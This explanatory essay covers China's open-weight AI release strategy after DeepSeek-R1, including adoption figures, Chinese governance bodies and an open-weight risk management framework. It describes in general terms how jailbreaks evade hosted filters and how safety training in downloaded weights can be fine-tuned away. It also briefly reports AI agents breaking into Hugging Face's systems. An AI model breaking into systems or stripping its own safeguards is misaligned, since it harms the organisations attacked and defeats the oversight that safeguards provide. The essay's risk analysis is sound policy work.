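# China's open-weights strategy after DeepSeek and its tension with frontier AI safety

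## Open weights, DeepSeek-R1 and the Chinese bodies that work on AI safety

Since January 2025, Chinese AI developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released most of their strongest language models as open weights, files that anyone can download, run and change. The Chinese government encourages this practice, which has made Chinese models a common starting point for software developers in other countries. Open-weight release also conflicts with much of frontier AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep the most capable AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Many of the protections this work has produced function only while the developer controls the model.

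### What a developer publishes and what it gives up

A language model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model turns an input into a useful output. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the largest open model in the world in August 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Global Times' *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*. The developer of an open-weight model posts its weights for download, along with a licence and the small files needed to run it, usually on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), stresses that anyone can then run the model outside the developer's own app and adapt it to new uses.

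For a model to be fully open source, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, expects developers to publish their training code and a detailed account of their training data as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which supplied that account of the data. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together, but most of what companies and officials call "open source" is open-weight only. The difference matters less for safety than one might expect, because somebody who wants to misuse a model needs only the weights. Withholding the data does, however, prevent outside researchers from repeating the training or checking which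 hazardous texts the model learned from.

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and people reach it through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The developer can screen requests, limit their number, close accounts and change the model for every user at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer loses by publishing the weights. The developer can no longer watch how people use the model or trace abuse to its source. Corrections reach only the users who choose to install them. The developer also cannot withdraw the model, whereas a company that keeps its model closed can still publish the weights later.

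Suppose someone asks the same model, both as a hosted service and as downloaded weights, for working code to break into a hospital's computer network. On the hosted service, the developer's input filter checks the request first. If the request gets through, it reaches a model trained to refuse such requests, and another filter may check the answer before the user sees it. The person may still find a wording that gets past all these safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Even then, the developer may have a record of the attempts, tied to an account. It can close the account and, once its engineers understand the jailbreak, block it for all users.

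On the person's own computer, there is no filter and no record unless the person installs them. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse, which is part of the weights, so anyone who has the weights can train it away. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Most people would not need to do this themselves, because a skilled team can remove the refusals once and upload the result for others to download. If the developer learns of the problem and publishes a safer model, the copy already on the person's disk still works as before.

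In practice the difference between the two cases is somewhat smaller. Some hosted services let customers train a model further, and Tse and colleagues point out that this can also override its safeguards. The weights are also useful only to someone who can run them. The largest models need a lot of specialised hardware, so the same framework places the risk at the frontier mainly with well-resourced actors. In the hospital example, the usefulness of the answer would depend on the model's ability and on what the person could have found elsewhere.

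Companies often offer both hosted models and downloadable weights. DeepSeek does both, and any filter around its hosted chatbot applies only to people who use that chatbot.

The hospital case is an example of misuse risk, the risk that people use a model to cause harm, especially through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. Safety researchers also worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Open weights directly affect misuse risk, but their effect on loss of control is much less settled. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. The effect could go either way, because a developer cannot recall or switch off copies of an open model, but some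 research into how models reason and whether they deceive requires direct access to the weights.

Harm can also be unintentional. A company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on its own ordinary data can weaken the safeguards without anybody noticing. A flaw in a popular open model also passes into the products other firms have built on it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of Chinese models

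In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced a model of this kind, o1, a few months earlier, but only as a hosted service. DeepSeek put R1's weights online under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, alteration or resale. The release alarmed investors, and the chip maker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any other company in US stock market history.

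R1 owed its effect partly to its Chinese origin. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reads the release as a signal that Chinese laboratories could come near the frontier despite those controls. R1's practical advantages also mattered. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that users chose R1 and its sister model V3 because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, not because they were the best at everything.

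Open release in China predated R1. Alibaba had been publishing its Qwen models for some time, and many Chinese laboratories had started out by building on Llama, an open model family from the American company Meta. R1 raised the standing of the practice. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of the loudest defenders of closed models in China, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Luong considers it unsettled whether Chinese openness reflects a real preference or an adaptation to scarce chips.

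Nobody can count the users of a model that runs on other people's machines, so every adoption figure is a proxy, usually downloads from Hugging Face. Meinhardt and colleagues give Chinese developers 17.1% of these downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, just ahead of American developers with 15.8%. In September 2025 Qwen passed Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, and Chinese models were the basis for 63% of new derivatives, the modified versions that other people publish. In its spring report Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41%. The difference between 17% and 41% doesn't measure a year's growth, because the periods differ and the totals behind the percentages apparently do too. Hugging Face attributes about half of all downloads to models from individuals and scattered groups with no clear home country, so a country's share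 depends heavily on how these downloads are treated.

Later figures are consistent with this. In August, Fortune (2026) reported 3 billion downloads for Qwen, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba told the magazine that, by its own count, others had built more than 300,000 derivatives on Qwen; Hugging Face's count in the autumn was more than 170,000. Ma (2026), writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports a South Korean think tank's finding that 49.3% of the models Korean accounts published between January and August 2026 were based on Chinese ones, up from 22% in 2025.

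Traffic is a better guide than downloads to what people run, because a downloaded model may sit unused. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Its six most popular models in July 2026 all came from Chinese organisations, according to *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, 龙's report for a Chinese financial news site. However, OpenRouter's customers are cost-conscious programmers, so they do not represent the whole market.

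The strongest open models are overwhelmingly Chinese, according to Tech.eu's summary of the Mozilla study, with Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 among the leaders. Closed American models remain ahead. The leading open models reach similar scores on some benchmarks two to five months after the closed ones, according to Hugging Face's autumn report, as summarised in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Mozilla estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish.

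This lag probably matters more for safety than download counts do. If an American company finds a dangerous ability in its newest hosted model and restricts access to it, the lag gives a first guess at how soon people will be able to download something comparable. It is only a guess because scores in coding or web design do not measure skill in cyberattacks or biology.

### The Chinese bodies

Several Chinese organisations influence how developers test and release these models, and their powers differ greatly. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024) arranges the country's AI policy in layers, from binding regulation down to voluntary measures. The bodies below fall within the same range.

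The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers China's export controls. It can require a company to obtain a licence before exporting certain technologies, so it is the only organisation in this group with the legal power to block a transfer abroad.

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, brings officials, companies and researchers together to write standards, with guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Most of its standards are recommendations, but companies have reason to follow them because regulators can use them to assess services. TC260 completed a security standard for generative AI on 29 February 2024, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #12*.

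The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It advises the ministry and tests AI models, but does not license or ban them. CAICT also helps lead the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an association of companies and research institutes. The alliance can collect pledges from its members but has no legal power to enforce them.

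Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that both trains and evaluates models. With Concordia AI, it wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which defines "red lines" (outcomes that a developer must treat as unacceptable) and "yellow lines" (early warnings that call for stronger precautions). The laboratory's influence is scientific, and no developer is obliged to adopt the framework.

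Concordia AI is an independent social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. It has no official authority, but it convenes experts, advises companies and publishes work that includes the newsletter just mentioned. It wrote the open-weight framework of Tse and colleagues with Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models. The framework is therefore useful evidence of what one major Chinese developer is willing to endorse publicly, but less useful as an outside assessment of open release.

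The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of existing institutions, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Its English name, however, suggests an agency like the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in late 2023. Its members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Among its prominent figures are the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council. It first appeared publicly in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

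As of June 2025, according to Singer and colleagues, the association mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government at home. It did not test models, although several of its members did. Its leaders said they had the government's support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, but the exact relationship was unclear. They suspect that Beijing backed the association more to get a seat at international meetings than out of worry about catastrophic risk. Some of the people involved are sincerely worried about that risk. Yao, for example, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would face elimination by more powerful machines if it did nothing.

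### The question before R1

CnAISDA appeared only weeks after R1 but was probably not a response to it, because Chinese support for such a body predates the model. Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference spoke in favour of a national safety institute in June 2024. The following month, the Communist Party's leadership included a system for supervising AI safety among its goals. In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that named a Chinese "AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is close to the association's eventual Chinese name.

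In April 2024, nine months before R1, Concordia AI published a report on the responsible open-sourcing of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other developers build. At least one Chinese organisation was therefore already treating the release of weights as a safety question in its own right when the best-known open models were still American.

According to *AI Safety in China #13*, a draft AI law that a group of legal scholars proposed in spring 2024 would have required developers to register "critical AI systems" with the government and have them tested every year. The category was vague but included foundation models above a certain level. Article 95 excluded free, open-source models from the law altogether, so on a plain reading a company could have avoided the duties that came with a very capable model by giving the model away. The draft had no legal force, but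 it shows that some Chinese experts were ready to favour open release in law well before DeepSeek made it a matter of national pride.

Chinese technical researchers had begun to study frontier risks before DeepSeek released R1, which complicates any claim that R1 turned Chinese institutes towards those risks. Concordia AI surveyed papers with substantial Chinese authorship from April 2023 to May 2024 and noted that evaluations increasingly covered chemical and biological misuse and power-seeking by AI systems. Earlier tests had concentrated on toxic language, bias and content that the authorities forbid.

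By late 2026 the debate had three main positions. Those who see open release as national strategy want Chinese developers to keep publishing strong models, because wide use spreads Chinese technology and reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. Advocates of risk management also favour openness, but want developers to test what an attacker could extract from the weights and to delay or restrict a release if the results are bad. Others want developers to withhold the weights of the most capable models, at least at first, because nobody can reverse a release.

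## The case for open release as national strategy

Supporters of open release can accept that powerful models are risky and still conclude that publishing them makes China safer. Their argument starts from a broad idea of security. Xi Jinping said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds the same pairing in a key Chinese regulation on generative AI. On this view, a country whose ministries and factories rely on foreign software is insecure even when the software works well, because the supplier can stop providing it.

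Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, trace this reasoning through recent Chinese scholarship. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, the AI scholar Gu Lingyun described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". Gu also worried that neither developers nor regulators can track the weights once people have modified and shared them.

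### Scarce chips and outside help

Chinese developers have far less computing power than their American competitors. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of the computing power of the United States and was two years behind as a result. Chinese companies also invest far less. Luong cites estimates that the four biggest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. A Bank of America estimate put Chinese spending as high as $98 billion, still far below the American figure.

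A company that publishes its weights gets other people to do part of the development work. Training a base model from scratch is very expensive, and anyone who starts from a published one avoids that cost. DeepSeek did this itself when it trained a smaller Qwen model from Alibaba to imitate R1's answers, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek claims that the resulting 32-billion-parameter model outperforms OpenAI's o1-mini. Wang Zhe of Beihang University and Xue Lan argue, in work that Luong summarises, that such sharing spreads the cost of development and lets laboratories try more technical approaches. The American computer scientist Andrew Ng, in Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, calls open release a "brilliant move" because it spreads knowledge faster between Chinese companies.

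Open release also shifts part of the computing load to other people's machines. Webster points out that a start-up with few chips struggles to serve its users while it trains its next model. A foreign customer who downloads the weights supplies the hardware, which may well include advanced Nvidia chips that the Chinese developer cannot buy.

It is hard to tell how much of the shortage this makes up for. Luong, citing data from Epoch AI, a research non-profit, reports that the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. That count measures activity, and many of the adaptations other people make are small models for narrow tasks. For an improvement made abroad to reach Alibaba's next flagship, Alibaba's engineers have to notice it, judge it worth having and repeat it in their own training, on their own chips. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January 2026 that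 the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all. The gap could have been wider without open release. But foreign competitors can use the same models, and Yoon warned in an early 2025 column, *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, that they might refine them and outcompete the Chinese companies that had paid for the training.

Publication may help Chinese chipmakers more directly. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, so a rival chip with impressive specifications can still run popular models badly. Engineers at Huawei can download an open model, find the operations that run slowly on their hardware and rewrite the software for them, without asking the developer. Liang told investors that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" the advantage that CUDA gives Nvidia. He also said that it took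 four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that production capacity remained a constraint, and published weights solve neither problem. DeepSeek could also give Huawei a private copy, but publication lets every chipmaker, cloud company and university work on the software at the same time.

### Weights that no supplier can withdraw

Government offices, banks and the armed forces often want to run models on machines with no outside connection. The legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei compare their options in a June 2026 article that Cheung and Wang summarise. With a closed foreign model, data leaves the country, Chinese authorities cannot inspect the system, and the owner can cut off the service. A closed domestic model keeps the data at home and allows oversight, but its owner can still cut users off. An organisation that holds the weights has none of these problems and can test the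 model or train it further on classified data.

Many local governments acted quickly on this kind of reasoning. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 report, weeks after R1's release, that at least 72 local agencies had built localised versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. According to Chinese state media, local data administrations and technical partners installed the models, trained them further, and kept DeepSeek's engineers informed of the results.

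However, this premise is a much clearer argument for possessing the weights than for publishing them. A ministry could hold a private copy of a closed model under a contract that forbids the developer to withdraw it. DeepSeek has reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies, and it could do the same with an unpublished one. Publication does have some advantages over a contract, since a small county office can get a copy without any bargaining power and keep it even if the developer fails or changes its terms. The main attraction for these users is that nobody can recall the weights, which is also largely why safety researchers object to releasing them.

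### Trust abroad, and Zhipu's change of course

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, shows how the strategic and commercial reasons combine. It began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University, and its flagship model in 2024 was closed. On 16 January 2025 the US Department of Commerce added it to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to listed organisations. DeepSeek released R1 four days later.

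In a November 2025 interview that Cheung and Wang quote, Li Zixuan, a director of product and AI strategy at Zhipu, said R1 had shown Zhipu's leaders that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from its API and partnerships. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," he said. He also gave a reason specific to Chinese companies. Zhipu could not enter the American market with a closed product, he said, because "people just don't accept your API". In July 2025 Zhipu published GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model, under the same permissive licence that DeepSeek had used for R1.

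One employee's account after the fact is not conclusive, but it fits the company's commercial position. A customer who runs GLM on its own servers does not have to send data to a Chinese company or worry about suddenly losing access. Zhipu also has no cloud business, so it has less to lose than a cloud company when customers run its models elsewhere.

Foreign developers have used Chinese weights even in projects that carry national prestige. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped fund, was Japan's largest model when it appeared in March 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek V3. This case suggests that developers may find Chinese weights useful without being eager to advertise them, so adoption is an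 imperfect sign of trust.

Some supporters in China want open release to spread Chinese rules as well as goodwill. Zhang argues that countries which adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that accompany them, and he calls this "using technology to carry rules". Critics abroad object to this influence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to the way Huawei spread its telecoms equipment, arguing that China gives away the weights, sells the technology around them and profits from the resulting dependence. A country does become dependent if it reaches the model through a Chinese cloud, as Huawei's customers in parts of Africa can. It is much less dependent if it has its own servers and engineers, since it can keep running the old version or switch to another open model.

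Open release also puts pressure on competitors. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) include among China's motives international prestige and the wish to undermine the revenue of American laboratories that sell access to closed models. A free model of nearly equal quality makes it harder for those laboratories, and for Chinese companies, to charge high prices. The Chinese companies hope to earn money indirectly, from cloud services, support and paid access to hosted versions, but Meinhardt and colleagues are unsure how lucrative this will be. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina's collection of specialists' comments, that the rising cost of training makes closed models increasingly tempting. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has sometimes withheld its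 strongest Qwen model, so not all Chinese companies find the commercial case for openness convincing.

### What official texts encourage, and on what terms

Official support for openness predates the models it now covers. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan already promoted "open source" and "open" collaboration, when the phrase referred mostly to shared software and research. Webster observes that the plan's drafters could not have known language models were coming. The phrase has since come to refer to open weights, while keeping some of its wider meaning.

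The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 made open release part of China's foreign policy. Meinhardt and colleagues write that the plan and a 2023 initiative both promote open-source AI and stress "equal rights to develop and use AI". They interpret this as an implicit contrast with American export controls and closed models. A right to use AI does not determine which models, if any, are too dangerous to publish.

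In its "AI+" plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy, the State Council encouraged universities and other academic organisations to count open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess performance. It also wrote of "helping Global South countries strengthen their AI capabilities", in Cheung and Wang's translation. Both measures encourage openness in general without addressing the release of models with dangerous abilities.

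Luong finds the same emphasis on open development in the 14th Five-Year Plan of 2021 and in the draft of the 15th, which covers 2026 to 2030. This repetition suggests that the government is probably serious about the goal, though Luong's evidence doesn't show what limits it might put on open development. The governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have also put millions into open-source AI. However, the state should not be credited with DeepSeek's success, because Meinhardt and colleagues find that the company had little or no direct state support before it became famous. They also warn that official backing could end, for example after a serious incident.

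Xi addressed the subject himself when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), has four points. In the first, he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also complained there about "overstretching the national security concept", which readers took as a rebuke to Washington. Near the end, he asked for constant work on measures "to forestall loss of control".

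Homeland Security Newswire concludes that Xi encouraged open source without conditions. This is correct for his first point, which does not require developers to test a model before publishing its weights. Webster objects to reading that point in isolation, and his argument is stronger. Xi asked for both openness and control in the same speech, and the laws and monitoring in his second point could easily apply to open models. Xi did not say which should take priority if the two conflict, and Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided.

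What Xi fears is less clear. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's collection, notes that the speech was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She adds that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Schaefer takes the speech as a sign that China will stay with open source for now, but expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects the two aims to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier.

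In the same week, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, issued an action plan for international cooperation on AI that, according to Homeland Security Newswire, tied open-source sharing to compliance systems. Such systems might cover licences, copyright and data protection as well as safety, so this is a weaker commitment than a rule requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities. Still, it shows that officials attached some conditions to openness.

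### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai and names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's summary of the agreement does not mention open source. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, lists a related objective, wider access to AI technologies and services, alongside promoting safe and ethical AI.

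Cheung and Wang nevertheless see open models as the main thing WAICO has to offer. They compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier to lend to developing countries, with models in place of loans. The comparison is limited because borrowers need the bank to get a loan, but anyone can download Qwen without WAICO. WAICO can more plausibly supply training, common standards and political backing. China could keep all the promises Xi made that week without publishing another model: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with six regional groupings and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

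The organisation has grown since July. None of the original 29 signatories was a G7 or EU country, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. By late November it had 38 signatories, and Russia's acceptance of the agreement had taken effect, according to a Russian news report, Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China was the first to ratify the agreement.

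### Who can run the largest models

The strategic case has to address the risk of misuse. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang in July 2026 that the most advanced Chinese models are now so large that publishing their weights changes little. Most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's national security, the engineer said, and the one actor with enough, the United States, already has stronger models.

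The premise about hardware is partly right. Even if each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters is compressed to half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of a good laptop. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at each step. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion out of a trillion for each piece of text. This design reduces calculation, but the machine still has to hold the whole model. Webster estimates that running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

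Full capacity, however, means serving many users quickly. An attacker may need only one copy, can tolerate slow answers and can rent the machines for a few days. Smaller versions also appear soon after the large ones. DeepSeek distilled R1, which has 671 billion parameters, into models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion, and the smallest of these run on ordinary computers. The distilled models are less capable than the original, so hardware remains a barrier, but an attacker without a data centre can still run a weaker model.

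More importantly, an attacker can use a version from which a skilled team has already removed the refusals, and altered versions can spread widely. Luong reports that in late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a video-captioning model that ByteDance had made by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The original Qwen model ranked fifth. ByteDance's version is harmless and, at seven billion parameters, small, but it shows that an altered model can reach more people than the original. To use an altered version of one of the largest models, people would still need the hardware to run it or a hosting company willing to do so.

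The engineer's claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the strategic case, which requires that many foreign companies and governments be able to run Chinese weights and build on them. Rakuten, an online retailer, adapted DeepSeek V3. Thousands of companies, universities, foreign states and criminal groups have fewer resources than the United States government but more than a hobbyist with a laptop, and can afford to rent servers. The claim also concerns threats to China, and an attack on a hospital in another country might not count as one.

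In Webster's more careful version of the argument, a model becomes a threat only in combination with people who have the expertise, resources and motive to use it. Officials would therefore have to ask whether any groups want to attack China and lack only a better open model. Webster leaves that question open. He adds that if the world blamed a Chinese model for a disaster, China could face recriminations like those over the Covid pandemic and lose the goodwill that open release was meant to earn.

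Several Chinese experts told Webster that China can wait, because American laboratories will probably meet any extraordinary danger first. A country some months behind can watch what happens and block its own next release if necessary. This is reasonable if the danger appears quickly and in public. It works less well if an American company keeps the discovery to itself, or if a dangerous capability comes to light only after a Chinese developer has published a model that has it.

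## The case for open release under risk management

A developer can reduce the risk of discovering dangerous abilities too late by testing for them before it publishes the weights. Advocates of risk management want developers to use the results to decide whether, when and to whom to release each model. They accept most of the benefits that supporters of open release claim, and they expect most models to pass. But they do not think a company can make one release decision for all its future models, because a model that is safe to publish may have an unsafe successor.

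The fullest Chinese statement of this position is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026. Tse and colleagues wrote it as a companion to the general framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Both documents cover six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, judging the result, reducing the risk and assigning responsibility. The general framework often assumes that the developer can control access, monitor use and withdraw a bad release. The open-weight version notes where that assumption fails and suggests what to do instead.

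It applies only to models whose abilities in dangerous fields approach or match the frontier, to leave ordinary releases alone. ByteDance's small video-captioning model, for instance, would almost certainly fall outside it. The analysis starts from the benefits of openness. For example, outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs.

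### Four dimensions of risk

Tse and colleagues adopt the general framework's red and yellow lines, which cover dangers including cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A developer judges where a model stands relative to these lines by considering four dimensions together: deployment environment, threat source, enabling capability and societal resilience. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) already used the first three.

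The deployment environment is the setting in which a model runs, including its purpose, the rules that apply and any oversight. The developer largely designs this setting for a hosted model, but a downloaded model may run in a hospital, a bank or a private home, under any country's laws, and the developer will usually never know where it is running.

A threat source is anyone or anything that could cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless engineer or a fault in the model. The framework distinguishes four groups by what they can do with the weights. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can adapt a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build it into a larger automated system. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the model developer's. The operator of a hosted service can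 refuse access to some of these people, but all of them can download open weights.

An enabling capability is an ability that a harmful plan requires. Evaluators focus mostly on bottlenecks, the abilities without which the plan would fail. If criminals can already write a convincing fraudulent email but cannot find a flaw in a hospital's software, a model that finds such flaws matters much more than one that writes better emails. A developer can test a hosted model with the filters and refusals that customers will encounter, but for published weights it has to estimate the most that a well-resourced team could get out of them.

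Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand the harm and recover from it. It is higher, for instance, where companies that sell custom-made DNA check what their customers order. In the framework, a model crosses a threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. This is an overall judgement, without a separate test or score for each dimension.

Because of these four dimensions, Tse and colleagues want developers to treat an open model as crossing a threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one. A hosted developer can tolerate a more capable model because its filters and account checks reduce some of the risk. Publishing the weights removes these protections and gives more kinds of people access. Tse and colleagues add that closed developers may trust their gatekeeping too much, and that thresholds for open models might rise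 over time if the wider community proves good at finding and fixing problems.

Resilience is the hardest dimension to apply. The framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society at the time of release", but open weights are released to many societies at once. They reach well-defended banks and poorly defended clinics on the same day, so a developer that considers only its own country will underestimate the risk elsewhere.

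Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions. A critic quoted in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This objection doesn't rule out a net benefit, but it suggests that defenders need a head start, which releasing a model to everyone at once cannot give them.

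### What an attacker could extract

A developer that wants to publish weights has to consider every version other people might make from them. Tse and colleagues recommend starting before training by estimating the "safety gap", which is the difference in dangerous ability between the model with and without its safeguards. They cite evidence that the gap widens as models grow, so the choice of model size affects how much harm the safeguards will have to prevent.

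After training, evaluators with full access to the weights carry out a worst-case analysis. They act as an attacker would, removing the safeguards and training the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. Tests in which people only type requests cannot replace this. When the American standards agency NIST (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, the model appeared more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models in the comparison, but NIST added that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway. The result therefore applies to the model as released and is weak evidence of what a determined user could turn it into.

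Even a worst-case test shows only what the testers managed to achieve, and a better attack might succeed where theirs failed. For this reason, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who ran many tampering attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, described their results as a lower bound. Tse and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on what attackers could extract. A developer with a poor testing team could publish a dangerous model in good faith.

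The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release raises or lowers a given risk relative to existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. If the same help is already cheap and easy to find, releasing another source adds little risk.

Tse and colleagues use this comparison to decide how much testing a release needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model about equal to them needs standard tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them needs only simpler checks. Most leading Chinese models are a few months behind the best closed models, and it is unclear whether that counts as "about equal" or "well below".

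A comparison of open and closed models is fairer when it is based on what an attacker could actually obtain from each with similar effort. A closed model that refuses a request, or that only vetted customers can use, is not a real alternative for an attacker, however capable it is. An open model of the same ability can then add a great deal of risk without advancing the state of the art.

Test results also go out of date, so the framework asks developers to test again after any significant change to a model's training data, its training methods, the tools it can use or the way it is released. For example, a developer that tested a chatbot should not rely on the old result once the model can run programs on its own.

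### Zones and release decisions

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. A model belongs in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the original and for the altered versions people are likely to make. The developer may then publish the full weights, with proper documentation and a way to learn about problems.

In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further precautions. The developer can let vetted researchers use the model, restrict downloads to approved users, or offer the model as a hosted service while it assesses whether to publish it. Tse and colleagues give the example of Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3.

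When a model is in the red zone, it has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends or postpones the release until it has evaluated the model again. A developer that discovers the problem only after publishing the weights can no longer suspend the release, but it can warn people, ask hosting sites to act and help defenders prepare.

Releasing the weights publicly affects the yellow zone most. Under the general framework, a developer can manage a yellow-zone model by checking who its customers are, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how people use it. All three measures fail once users have their own copies, and the developer can no longer ensure that outputs are labeled as AI-generated. A hosted yellow-zone model can be released with controls, but a developer planning to release weights should in practice wait or restrict who gets them. Restricting downloads is also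 unreliable, because a single approved user can make the weights public by sharing the files.

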